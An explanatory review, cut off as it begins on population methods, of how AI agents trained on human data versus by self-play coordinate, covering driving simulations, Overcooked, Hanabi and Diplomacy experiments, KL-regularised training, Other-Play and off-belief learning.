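# Coordination between humanlike and non-humanlike AI agents in a shared environment

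## What makes an AI agent humanlike, and when does the difference matter?

AI agents are programs that observe their surroundings and choose actions. Some learn from records of what people did in similar situations. Others learn by trial and error to get a high score, and may end up acting in ways no person would. The two kinds can share a road, a game or a market, and an agent that does well with its own kind may do badly with the other.

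In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated car only to arrive safely. It earned +1 for reaching its destination, −1 for hitting something or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. The reward did not cover lanes, following distance or giving way. The car learned to drive very fast and squeeze through narrow gaps, and it finished an average trip in 38 time steps, compared with 64 for a version held close to human driving. If the fast car met a car that had learned from human drivers, the second car might slow at a junction and leave a space in front, as a person would, and the fast car might take that space. The two could collide even though each was driving as it had been trained to.

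An agent's policy is the rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation. A reward is a number the agent receives for what happens, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the total reward. A humanlike agent makes choices close to those people make in the same situation, while a non-humanlike agent's choices may differ widely. Most real agents fall somewhere in between, and how a developer makes an agent gives a fair first guess of where it falls.

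### How developers make agents

The most direct way to make an agent humanlike is behaviour cloning, which trains a model on records of people acting in various situations to predict the action each person took. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, cloned players of a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks make soup together, using about 16 recorded games between people for each kitchen. Clones act much like people at first but tend to drift, because a small error takes the clone into a situation that its training data hardly covers, where it errs again. Some of the cloned cooks kept walking into each other until the researchers added a rule that made a stuck cook move at random.

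Researchers also use clones, and agents built on them, as human proxies, which stand in for people in experiments. Results from a proxy are evidence about people only to the extent that the proxy resembles them.

Reward training can repair much of the drift. The developer freezes the clone, then trains a new agent by reward while charging it for departing from the clone. This charge is a KL penalty (for Kullback–Leibler divergence). For the cars of Cornelisse and colleagues, training minimised

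reward-training loss + λ · Σ τ(a) log [τ(a) / π(a)],

where τ(a) is the clone's probability of action *a*, π(a) is the agent's, the sum runs over all actions, and the penalty is an average over the situations the agent itself gets into. Suppose the clone waits at a junction 70% of the time and goes 30% of the time. An agent with the same habits pays nothing. An agent that goes 99% of the time pays about 2.6λ. The weight λ therefore decides how humanlike the result is: at zero the human data has no influence, and at very high values the agent is nearly the clone again.

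In pure self-play, an agent learns without human data by training with or against copies of itself, which improve as it does. It learns whatever behaviour earns reward with those copies, whether or not a person would behave that way. Self-play agents are usually not very humanlike, and Carroll and colleagues found that theirs were poor predictors of how people played with them. Self-play can also teach agents to rely on their copies' cooperation. The driving policies in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) negotiated intersections without collisions in constructed tests, but relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate.

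Explicit planners search through possible sequences of actions and pick the best, so they do not need to learn a policy. One planner that Carroll and colleagues built for the soup game computed the best joint plan for both cooks, took its own first step, observed what the partner did, and planned again. It always assumed that its partner would follow the best plan too. It did badly when paired with a human proxy, largely because it expected efficient movement and the proxy wasted time, as people do. A planner can use a model of human behaviour instead, so how humanlike an agent is depends on what it assumes about its partner rather than on whether it plans.

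Language models are harder to classify. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate writers by predicting the next word in a huge body of text, most of it written by people. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions or reason its way to correct answers. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested models from both stages on transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. The pretrained models predicted people's responses better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average gap was small, about 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-following and 0.14 for reasoning, but it is growing. In the Qwen family, the instruction-following gap rose from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations. Further training doesn't always have this effect. A model that developers trained further on such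 experiments got better at predicting people's responses in new ones. These findings cover only single responses, so they don't show how language models behave when they bargain or cooperate.

### How researchers measure humanlikeness

The most common test of whether an agent is humanlike is to show it a situation that a person faced and check whether it makes the same choice. Researchers who model human chess play call the share of moves that match move-matching accuracy. The record is 57.1%, set by Maia-3, a model trained to imitate human players (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026, *Chessformer*). *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) compared an earlier imitation model with engines built to win. The imitation model matched about 53% of human moves, the self-play engine Leela about 44%, and Stockfish, which relies on search, about 40%. A typical position has about 30 legal moves,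 so even 40% is far above chance. Strong engines and people often agree, presumably because many positions have one obviously good move.

The same comparison shows that an agent is humanlike only relative to a particular group of people. An older clone, trained on games by players with a modest rating of about 1100, matched 46% of the strongest group's moves, while one version of Leela, trained without human games, matched 49%.

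Accuracy measures only how often the agent's top choice matches what people did. Cross-entropy loss is a finer score. It averages the negative logarithm of the probability the agent gave to each action people took, so the loss is much higher when the agent gives a common human action a probability near zero.

Another approach compares the overall mix of actions, such as how often people and agents click, scroll or type, rather than individual choices. *COGENT* (2026), which describes a system for simulating computer users, reports both kinds of measure. The system picked the person's exact action 59.8% of the time, against 52.2% for a standard computer-use agent, and cut the distance between the agent's mix of action types and the human mix from 0.125 to 0.045. The two measures need not improve together, because an agent could click exactly as often as people do but always at the wrong moment.

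Another approach is cross-play, which pairs agents that learned separately and records how well they do. If an agent plays well with policies cloned from people, it has probably picked up some of the same habits. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) used all three approaches to check human proxies for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and rely on hints. Its two-player proxies played well with such clones and predicted human moves nearly as accurately as the clones did. They gave hints on 45% and 48% of the turns when they could, compared with 47% in the human records. The researchers have not yet confirmed the likeness by having people play with the proxies.

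Other agents then each played 1,000 two-player games with the proxies, with a maximum score of 25 per game. A separate test measured how well the agents predicted human moves.

| Agent | Mean score with human proxies | Prediction loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, which uses no human data | 21.04 | 1.33 |
| Reward training with a clone as partner | 19.41 | 10.82 |
| Reward training with a KL penalty | 12.76 | 0.96 |
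| Clone | 2.12 | 0.86 |

The clone predicted human moves best but was the worst partner. It had learned from only 1,858 games, so it could make mistakes in unfamiliar positions, and in Hanabi three mistakes end the game with a score of zero. The agent that trained with a clone as its partner gave many human moves almost no probability but still scored 19.41, because it had learned to play well with a humanlike partner, which does not require playing like one.

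Prediction tests can also mislead because they return the agent to the person's own history before every choice, so the agent never faces the consequences of its earlier decisions. Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *mini-psych-agent*, let language-model agents play through 25 psychological tasks on their own and scored each action by the probability that a model of human choices gave it. Some agents scored at least as well as people but behaved oddly over the whole run. In one task about choosing between doors, an agent repeated its first choice 95.8% of the time, compared with a simulated human average of 49.5%.

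An agent that always makes the most common human choice can get a higher average log-probability under a model of human behavior than one that varies as people do. Suppose people choose A 70% of the time and B 30%. An agent that always chooses A scores log 0.7, or −0.36, while one that matches human variation scores only 0.7 log 0.7 + 0.3 log 0.3, or −0.61. In a memory task, Cao and colleagues calculated that a policy of always answering "no match" would outscore real participants. The KL divergence between the agent's choices and the human model's corrects this, because it is zero only when the agent varies as the human model does.

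People can also judge how humanlike an agent is. In *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025), 19 evaluators tried to tell simulated movements from human ones. They had the most trouble with a pen-handling task, where the visible differences are slight, so passing as human on that task is weaker evidence that an agent moves like a person.

### Humanlike in one respect, and not necessarily good

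An agent can pass one of these tests and fail another because people have many habits and training usually targets only a few. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) treats how long people ponder and when they resign as separate things to model, and reports that no earlier engine was known to model either. Even in its choice of moves, an agent may resemble people in some ways and not others. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) looked for documented human biases in the original Maia, an early chess engine that imitates human play, and found most of them. But Maia showed no more aversion to backward moves than the engine Leela did, although human players tend to overlook or avoid them.

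An agent that behaves like a person is not necessarily safe or a good teammate. The most realistic imitator that Cornelisse and colleagues tested caused collisions in 1.6% of simulated trips among recorded human traffic, compared with 0.6–0.7% for less realistic cars trained with reward and a little human data. The Hanabi clone is humanlike move by move but nearly useless as a teammate.

### When the difference matters

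Whether unlike agents get into trouble depends heavily on the game, in the broad sense of any situation where one agent's result depends on what others do. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, give the standard definitions. A best response is a policy that earns the most against a given set of other policies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the rest, so that nobody gains by changing alone. If V is a player's expected total reward, then for every player *i* and every alternative policy π′,

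V_i(π_i, π_others) ≥ V_i(π′, π_others).

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so playing an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent, whether a beginner, a grandmaster or a copy of yourself. If your opponent departs from the equilibrium, they gain nothing by definition, and because the payoffs sum to zero, you lose nothing. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) notes that this guarantee is lost outside two-player zero-sum games.

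The assumption that the other player will act perfectly fails most clearly in a common-payoff game, where all players receive the same reward and one player's error lowers it for everyone. Carroll and colleagues compare two small decision trees. In the competitive one, the agent expects 3 points against a perfect opponent and gets 7 when the opponent errs. In the cooperative one, the agent tries for 8 points, but its partner errs and both get 1, the worst possible result.

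Most interactions in life are mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Two drivers each want to get ahead, but they care much more about avoiding a crash, so *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treats driving as close to a common-payoff game.

Diplomacy, a board game of shifting alliances, shows how much the setting matters. In a two-player version, a self-play agent built by Bakhtin and colleagues decisively beat top human players. They tested the seven-player version only between AI agents. There, an agent trained by the same method and a strong agent built on human data each did poorly when playing alone against six copies of the other. The self-play agent scored 11% and the human-data agent scored 1.1%, where an equal share would be 14.3%.

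The smallest game with this problem has two players and two actions. Both players choose left or right at the same moment, and both receive the number in the table.

| | B chooses left | B chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses left** | 1 | 0 |
| **A chooses right** | 0 | 1 |

"Both left" and "both right" are each an equilibrium and a convention, meaning one of several workable ways to coordinate that succeeds only if the others follow it too. Suppose agent A learned always to go left and agent B always to go right. Each scores 1 with a copy of itself, but they score 0 together. Both are competent, since 1 is the maximum score and each agent's policy is a best response to the partners it trained with. If a partner goes left with probability *p*, going left earns *p* on average and going right earns 1 − *p*, so the better choice depends only on whether *p* is above one half. A therefore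 needs information about B, which more skill at the game would not provide.

How much A can assume depends on who B might be. In zero-shot coordination, agents must coordinate at their first meeting with a partner that trained separately and, in the strict sense of the term, by the same method. Other-Play is a training method for this case, and *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) stresses that neither agent can learn from any record of the other's behaviour. Ad hoc teamwork is broader, covering unfamiliar teammates that may have been trained by any method and have agreed on nothing beforehand. A humanlike and a non-humanlike agent meeting on a road face an ad hoc teamwork problem.

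Training on human data does not determine which convention an agent will follow, because people have several. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an experiment in which two copies of a language model had to clear the way for an emergency vehicle. One had further training on a US rule of pulling over to the right, and the other on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 without the extra training.

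## Why do agents trained with their own copies fail with humanlike partners?

A self-play agent can fail with a humanlike partner for two reasons. It may have settled on a convention that its partner does not follow, like the drivers who pull over to opposite sides. Or it may count on its partner to make the best move every time, which people often don't. These problems often occur together, but either can occur alone, since two flawless players can follow clashing conventions and a player who knows the right convention can still make a mistake.

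### How self-play settles on a convention

In the game from the last section, two players score 1 if they both choose left or both choose right. An agent learning it by self-play starts out choosing almost at random, say left 51% of the time. Its copy does the same, so choosing left earns 0.51 on average and choosing right earns 0.49. Training makes left a little more likely, which raises the reward for choosing left, and this continues until both copies always choose left. An agent that started at 49% would end up always choosing right. Two runs with different random starts therefore settle on the same side only half the time, so agents from different runs average 0.5 together, although each scores 1 with its own copy. In a game with ten such choices that all had to match, about one pair of runs in a thousand would agree.

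Further training does not undo the choice, because once two cooperating copies have found a solution that works, neither gains by trying another one alone. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, contrast this with competitive games, where a fixed habit gives the opposing copy something to exploit, so self-play keeps producing new situations to learn from. They built a small grid world in which two agents had to step onto two different target squares. Self-play agents did badly with partners from other training runs, although they only had to work out who would take which square.

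Communication conventions can be even harder for an outsider to guess. In Hanabi, a hint tells a player which of their own hidden cards have a certain colour or number. Carroll and colleagues describe agents that learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable. This works well between copies, which share the convention. A person who gets the hint "red" learns which cards are red, but has no reason to play the newest one.

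More computing power would not solve this. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives language as an example. Agents that learned a cooperative game from scratch and could send each other any message would almost certainly not end up speaking English, however long they trained.

### Expecting a perfect partner

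An agent can also fail when there is only one sensible plan, if its partner doesn't do their part. In the two decision trees from the last section, the AI moves first and a person second. In the zero-sum tree, the AI avoids the branch where a perfect opponent could do it the most damage, so it gets at least the 3 points it expects, however the person replies. In the common-payoff tree, it goes left because a perfect partner would then give them both 8 points. It can't get more than 8 there, and if the person chooses the other reply, they both get 1.

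How much this matters depends on how often the partner errs. Suppose the AI in the common-payoff game also had a safe move worth 5 whatever the person did. If the person makes the best reply with probability *q*, going left earns

8*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 7*q*

on average, which is more than 5 only if *q* is above 4/7, or about 57%. An agent that has trained with copies of itself has learned from partners that almost always make the best reply, so it will go left even with a partner who gets it right only 40% of the time.

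Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a kitchen in Overcooked, the soup-making game. The person is standing near the plates and a finished soup, while the AI faces a second pot that still needs an onion. Because of the kitchen's layout, the fastest plan is for the person to fetch the onion and the AI to deliver the soup, but the person seems to be going for a plate. If the AI assumes that the person will follow the fastest plan, it will also go for a plate, and nobody will fetch the onion.

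The soup-game planner from the last section gives the clearest evidence that this expectation does harm by itself. The planner has no habits left over from training with copies, because it replans after every step. Yet with a human proxy it still scored far below a planner that knew the proxy's actual policy. Planners also need that partner model to be accurate. When the planner instead used a model cloned from other players, it and the proxy often got stuck in loops and earned little or nothing. These tests covered only two kitchens because planning takes so much computation.

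### The Overcooked study

Carroll and colleagues then compared ways of training agents by reward in the cooking game Overcooked, an experiment that became standard. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 700 papers on zero-shot coordination that use Overcooked. In the 2019 version, players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup on a plate and serve it. Each soup earns both players 20 points, and a game lasts 400 steps.

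The researchers designed five kitchens, most of which were meant to make coordination hard in a particular way. Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily bump into each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, the two cooks are better placed for different jobs. Coordination Ring is a loop, so the cooks need to go round it in compatible directions. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can make and serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across a counter is quicker than carrying them round it.

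One agent learned by self-play. Another came from a population of three agents that trained with one another, with the worst repeatedly replaced by an altered copy of the best. A third learned with a clone of human players as its partner. In most kitchens, it began with self-play and gradually switched to the clone, because agents that started with a competent clone tended to let it do all the work.

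To keep the test fair, the researchers split their records of human games in two and trained a separate clone on each half. One clone was the training partner, and the other was the human proxy for the test. They also trained a reference agent directly with the proxy to estimate how well any agent could do with it.

The self-play and population-trained agents did very well when paired with themselves but much worse with the proxy, where they struggled to match even a plain clone. The proxy's mistakes explain only part of the drop, since the reference agent did far better with the same partner. The agent trained with a clone came closer to the reference agent's performance. All of these results come from simulation, with one clone standing in for people and another used in training, and the two clones are probably more like each other than either is like a person.

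The researchers then recruited 60 people online and had each play all five kitchens with one of the three agents. The agent trained with a clone scored higher than the other two agents in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Across all five kitchens, it scored higher than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained agent (p < .01). These results exclude 41 games that were broken or in which people seemed to be testing the AI, for example by getting in its way, rather than trying to cook. With those games included, the advantage over the population-trained agent remained, but the advantage over the self-play agent fell just short of significance (p = .06). The results with real people therefore agree with the simulations but are weaker evidence.

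Carroll and colleagues suggest that the gap was smaller with real people because people adapt to their partner and the fixed human proxy does not. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent always took the same route to deliver a soup, even when a person was standing in the way. People could learn to keep that route clear, while the proxy would go on blocking it. A test with a fixed human proxy may therefore exaggerate how badly a self-play agent does with people.

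The researchers also watched the games and speculated about what went wrong. In Coordination Ring, a self-play agent usually played as if everyone would move in the same direction, clockwise or anticlockwise, for a given part of the task. People had no fixed preference, so the two kept colliding until the person gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only the top pot and sometimes stood waiting for the person to deliver the soup from it, while the person was busy filling the bottom one. The agent trained with a clone used both pots.

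### Unfamiliar situations

Carroll and colleagues raised another possible explanation. Clones behave more erratically than self-play agents, so an agent that trains with one encounters a wider variety of situations. Perhaps that variety helps, and the clone's resemblance to people hardly matters. The researchers thought this explanation unlikely, partly because the planner can handle any situation and still did badly. Later work suggests that they underestimated this explanation.

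*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Dizdarevic et al., 2025) uses a toy game to show how failures caused by unfamiliar situations can look like a clash of conventions. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. This lights a numbered bulb, and Bob can tell which animal she saw from whether the number is odd or even. He can answer correctly whichever button Alice prefers, so they don't need to agree on a convention. But Bobs trained by self-play failed with new Alices because they had learned only about the few bulbs that their own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got every answer right.

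The researchers then trained ten self-play agents in each of the original kitchens and paired them with one another. They trained ten more agents that still played only with their own copies but started each game from a position that had come up when different agents played together.

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play, with own copy | Ordinary self-play, with another run | Varied starts, with another run |
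|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

Two of the kitchens had almost no gap, and varied starts recovered much of the loss in the other three. Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked mostly tests whether agents can handle unfamiliar positions, but that goes a little too far for Coordination Ring. Varied starts also raised agents' score with their own copies there, to 269, which leaves a gap of 71 points. Clockwise and anticlockwise routes both work in this kitchen, so some of the remaining gap may well be a real clash of conventions.

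Their own newer kitchens show such clashes much more clearly. In one, only one cook can see which recipe to make. That cook can show the other the recipe by pressing a button, which loses a few points, or can signal it without losing points, for example by putting an ingredient on the counter. Self-play agents invented signals of the second kind and scored 154 with their own copies, but −55 with agents from other runs, since wrong dishes lose points. Training from varied starts raised that only to −17, because an agent that can handle any position still can't know what a stranger's signal means.

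These tests involved only AI agents, and agents that coordinate well with one another may still do badly with people. In Cramped Room, the self-play agents scored almost as well with agents from other runs as with their own copies. But in the 2019 study, people in that kitchen scored better with the agent trained with a clone than with the self-play agent. Hanabi provides a clearer example. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) tested Hanabi agents trained by self-play with a strong bonus for keeping their choices varied. Agents from separate runs scored 24.43 out of 25 with each other, as well as they did with their own copies, but 11.64 with the human proxies that Dizdarević and colleagues built. The runs had all learned much the same way of playing, which differed from the way humans play.

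Carroll and colleagues had also wondered whether self-play would work better if a single agent learned many different kitchens, since it might then need more general ways of coordinating. Jha and colleagues later tested this with 80 people. Agents trained by self-play across a huge range of computer-generated kitchens scored higher with people than those trained by self-play in the test kitchen alone. The 2019 result therefore holds for self-play in a single kitchen, but not for every kind of self-play.

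Training in varied environments does not entirely remove conventions either. Zhang and colleagues tested a foraging task in which two agents earn a reward only by standing on the same one of two goals. Self-play agents trained with many goal positions coped well with new positions but still did worse with partners from other training runs. In Counter Circuit, some agents trained across many kitchens tended to turn to the pot when they stood just below it with an onion, while others tended to walk past it.

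### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

Bakhtin and colleagues tested the same ideas in Diplomacy, a much larger game in which players compete as well as cooperate. They used a version without messages, so players can communicate only through their moves. On each turn, their self-play agent, DORA, uses a neural network to propose promising orders for every player. A search then finds an approximate equilibrium among those orders. DORA plays its part of that equilibrium, and the result trains the network for later games. Because a turn can offer more than 10²⁰ possible actions, the search also tries small changes to the proposed orders to find good ones that the network missed.

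In the two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, DORA played 26 games against five leading players, including the one ranked first on a popular Diplomacy website. The players could practise against DORA as much as they liked beforehand. DORA won all 13 of its games as Austria, the easier side. Its average score was 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck in its random choices.

Self-play was enough here because the game is zero-sum and has only two players. Such a game may have many equilibria, but they all give a player the same expected result, and a strategy from one equilibrium is still safe against a strategy from another. So it doesn't matter which equilibrium self-play finds, unlike in the left-right game.

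DORA only approximates an equilibrium, so it has weaknesses. An opponent trained specifically to exploit it won 90.5% of the time. The human players did not find those weaknesses.

The full game has seven players. Their scores still add up to a fixed total, but with more than two players this no longer guarantees that an equilibrium strategy is safe. For example, two players may both gain by attacking a third, but they have to agree on which unit attacks and which one supports it. A support order works only if it exactly matches the attack, so each way of assigning these roles is a separate convention.

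Bakhtin and colleagues put one agent in a game of Diplomacy with six copies of another. The humanlike side was SearchBot, from *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020). They trained a model to imitate players in 46,148 human games, then added a search that improves each move. SearchBot is therefore not a pure imitator, but it did well with real people, averaging 26.6% of the score over 116 anonymous online games, where an equal share among the seven players would be 14.3%. The table also includes HumanDNVI-NPU, an agent that began with human data and then trained by self-play.

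| One agent | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs | Among six HumanDNVI-NPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 11.0% | 7.5% and 3.2% (separate runs) | 2.2% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

DORA and SearchBot each did badly when the other kind was in the majority, as one would expect if they followed different conventions. If DORA's 11.0% only meant that it was a slightly weaker player than SearchBot, SearchBot should have done well among six DORAs, but it got almost nothing.

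The most informative games are those between two separate runs of DORA, which used the same method and differed only in their random starting points. A single DORA from one run scored 7.5% among six from the other, and 3.2% when the runs were swapped. A large difference in skill is unlikely, since the runs shared a method. Neither had learned from people, so distance from human play cannot explain the low scores either. Self-play had apparently led the two runs to different conventions, as it can in the left-right game.

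Skill can make up for some of the mismatch. DORA scored 22.8% when playing against six copies of DipNet, a weaker agent that only imitates human play. That is well above an equal share, but SearchBot scored 49.4% against the same opponents.

HumanDNVI-NPU shows how much the starting point matters. Researchers first trained its networks on human games, then by self-play with a method close to DORA's. During self-play, the orders it considered always came from the original human model, which the researchers never updated. It scored 36.3% among six SearchBots, more than three times DORA's score. Its newer type of neural network does not explain the gap, since SearchBot with the same type scored only 13.9% among six ordinary SearchBots. Self-play had made it better at a humanlike way of playing, but it still did very badly as the outsider among six DORAs, where it scored 3.2%.

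That advantage shrank as self-play continued. The 36.3% came from stopping early, after 50,000 training updates, and the score fell to 28.4% after 300,000. A version that did update its source of orders during training scored 20.5% after 100,000 updates and 18.6% after 300,000. Starting from human data helps, but the agent still drifts away from human play during self-play. Developers can limit this drift with a KL penalty, which a later section covers.

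The seven-player results for DORA discussed so far all come from games between AI agents. In their 2022 study, Bakhtin and colleagues entered a retrained DORA in a tournament with people ranging from beginners to experts. Each game had one AI and six people, who knew that an AI was playing but not which player it was. DORA's average score over 50 games was 13%, with a standard error of 3 points, and it ranked 32nd of the 43 players who had played at least five games. Two agents trained with a penalty for departing from human play averaged 26% and 27%.

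DORA did about as well with people as an average participant, which confirms that self-play alone does not produce an outstanding player of the seven-player game. It did much worse among six copies of a different AI agent. Six identical agents are an unusually hard group to join because they all share the same conventions, while six people may not. A later section covers how much the mix of players matters.

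### Do more capable agents do better?

The most recent evidence suggests that whether this problem fades as AI systems improve depends on the goal their developers set. Chirra and colleagues had language models write computer programs to play the newer Overcooked kitchens, and let them test and revise their programs through self-play. When the goal was the highest possible score with a copy, the more capable models wrote programs that scored higher with copies, but their scores fell more when they were paired with a program from another run. This was because the more capable models were better at finding specialised conventions, which an outside partner would not know.

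The more capable models also wrote programs that worked better with unknown partners when that was the goal. In the kitchen where ordinary self-play agents had scored 154 with copies of themselves and −55 with agents from other runs, GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 138 with copies and 137 with programs from other runs. The programs were tested only with other AI-written programs, so the result does not show how well they would work with people.

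## Can an agent learn to work with humanlike partners without human data?

Recording how people play is slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to train agents to work with people without human data. Other-Play shuffles the names of things during training, so that arbitrary habits stop working. Off-belief learning prevents agents from inventing private codes. Population methods train an agent with many different partners, in the hope that people will resemble some of them. These methods can produce agents that do fairly well with people and with human proxies. But an agent can't learn from any of them which arbitrary conventions people have chosen, such as which side of the road to drive on.

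### Other-Play

Imagine you and a stranger each have to pull one of ten levers at the same moment. If you both pull the same one, you each get its points, and otherwise you get nothing. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9.

A self-play agent will settle on one of the nine 1-point levers, because matching its copy there earns more than matching on the 0.9-point lever. But nothing distinguishes those nine levers from each other, so agents from two separate training runs will pick the same one only one time in nine, and average 0.11 points. They would earn 0.9 points if both pulled the 0.9-point lever, the only one they can both single out.

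Other-Play changes training so that agents find this solution. Before each practice game, it shuffles the numbers of the nine identical levers separately for each copy, so lever 3 for one copy may be lever 7 for the other. Always pulling "number 3" now earns 1/9 on average, even with a copy. The shuffle leaves out the 0.9 lever, because no other lever has the same reward, so pulling it still earns 0.9. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* reports experiments in which agents from separate runs all learned to pull it.

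More generally, let J(π₁, π₂) be the average total reward when two policies play together. Self-play looks for the policy π that maximises J(π, π). Other-Play maximises the average of

J(π, φ(π))

over every relabelling φ that leaves the rules and rewards of the game unchanged. Such a relabelling is a symmetry of the game. If two designers cannot agree on labels in advance, their agents are equally likely to end up with any of the relabelled versions of a policy, so this average is also the score they should expect when their agents meet.

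In Hanabi, the five colours are interchangeable, so Other-Play shuffles them. A code in which "red" means "play your newest card" then fails, because the partner may see the red cards as blue. Agents from one self-play method scored 24 out of 25 with their own copies but only 2.5 with agents from other runs. Adding Other-Play raised the score with agents from other runs to 15.3. For a stronger version of the method, which also trained agents to predict whether a card was playable, Other-Play raised that score from 17.7 to 22.1.

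The researchers also ran a small test with 20 members of a board game club. With an Other-Play agent, they averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games. With a self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85% of games. Players kept their points when they ran out of lives, so these scores aren't comparable with those from tests that count such games as zero. Each person played each agent only once, but the Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and lower on three.

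One limitation of Other-Play is that someone has to supply the symmetries, and Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that finding them is computationally hard. Some private codes also survive the shuffling. One Other-Play agent in Hanabi used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are named.

The third is that a game can have several solutions that treat all labels alike. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives an example with two levers and two rounds. If the players match in the first round, they can both repeat their choice or both switch. Either plan works and neither depends on the levers' names, but a player who repeats will not match one who switches.

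Other-Play at least seems to work despite differences in how programmers implement it. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, trained agents with 11 versions of the code in Yokai, another cooperative card game. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. Zero-shot coordination in the strict sense requires this compatibility between implementations, but it doesn't show that the agents can work with people, who aren't trained with Other-Play.

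### Off-belief learning

If your partner in Hanabi tells you that one of your cards is green, the rules guarantee that it is. If you both habitually hint colours only for playable cards, you can also infer that you should play it, but a stranger may not share that habit. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) introduces a method that lets an agent use the guaranteed information without relying on such habits.

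The method starts with a fixed policy, π₀, which usually acts at random. It then trains a new policy, π₁, to choose the best action on the assumption that π₀ made all the past moves and π₁ will make all the future ones. The value of an action *a* is

Σ P(*h* | what the agent has seen, π₀) · (reward from *a* in *h*, plus later rewards under π₁),

where *h* is a possible hidden state, such as the cards in the agent's hand, and the sum runs over all of them. A random player is as likely to hint at a useless card as at a useful one. So the agent learns from the hint that its card is green, but learns nothing from the fact that its partner chose to give that hint.

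In practice, the researchers first train a network on π₀'s games to guess the hidden cards. To train π₁, they repeatedly replace the real hidden cards with the network's guess, play on until the agent's next turn, and use the result to update the policy.

They illustrate the method with another cat-or-dog game. Alice sees the animal. She can turn a light on, leave it off, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal too, or end the game and earn 1 point. Bob can then guess the animal, which earns 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or stop and earn 0.5.

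Self-play agents use the light as a code and earn 10 with their own copies. But some runs use "on" for a cat and others for a dog, so when agents from different runs are paired, about half the pairs lose 10. With off-belief learning, Bob treats the light as if Alice had set it at random. A guess would then be worth 0 on average, so he stops and takes 0.5. Alice therefore expects 0.5 from using the light, 1 from ending the game, and 10 − 5 = 5 from removing the barrier. She removes it, and agents from different runs earn 5.

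This depends on treating the past and the future differently. In ordinary level-k reasoning, the first level responds to a partner who always acts at random. Alice would then have no reason to spend points on the barrier, because Bob would ignore what he saw. In the experiment, these level-1 agents ended the game.

Off-belief learning can be repeated. Level 2 uses the finished level-1 policy as its π₀, level 3 uses level 2, and so on. Since level-1 agents tend to give useful hints, a level-2 agent can take a hint as a sign that the hinted card is useful. Conventions return, but they build on sensible play rather than accidents of training. Hu and colleagues proved that, in games where players take turns, each starting policy leads to exactly one result if training includes a little randomness in the agent's choices. Separate runs should therefore learn the same conventions.

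The researchers tested this in two-player Hanabi, including with a clone of human players.

| Agent | With own copy | With another run | With a human clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 shows that an agent can score nearly 21 points in Hanabi without conventions. The higher levels gain most of the points that conventions add, and they also score better with the clone.

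### Many different partners

Population methods keep arbitrary habits and expose an agent to so many of them that it learns to cope with whatever its partner does. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) tested the best-known example, Fictitious Co-Play, in Overcooked.

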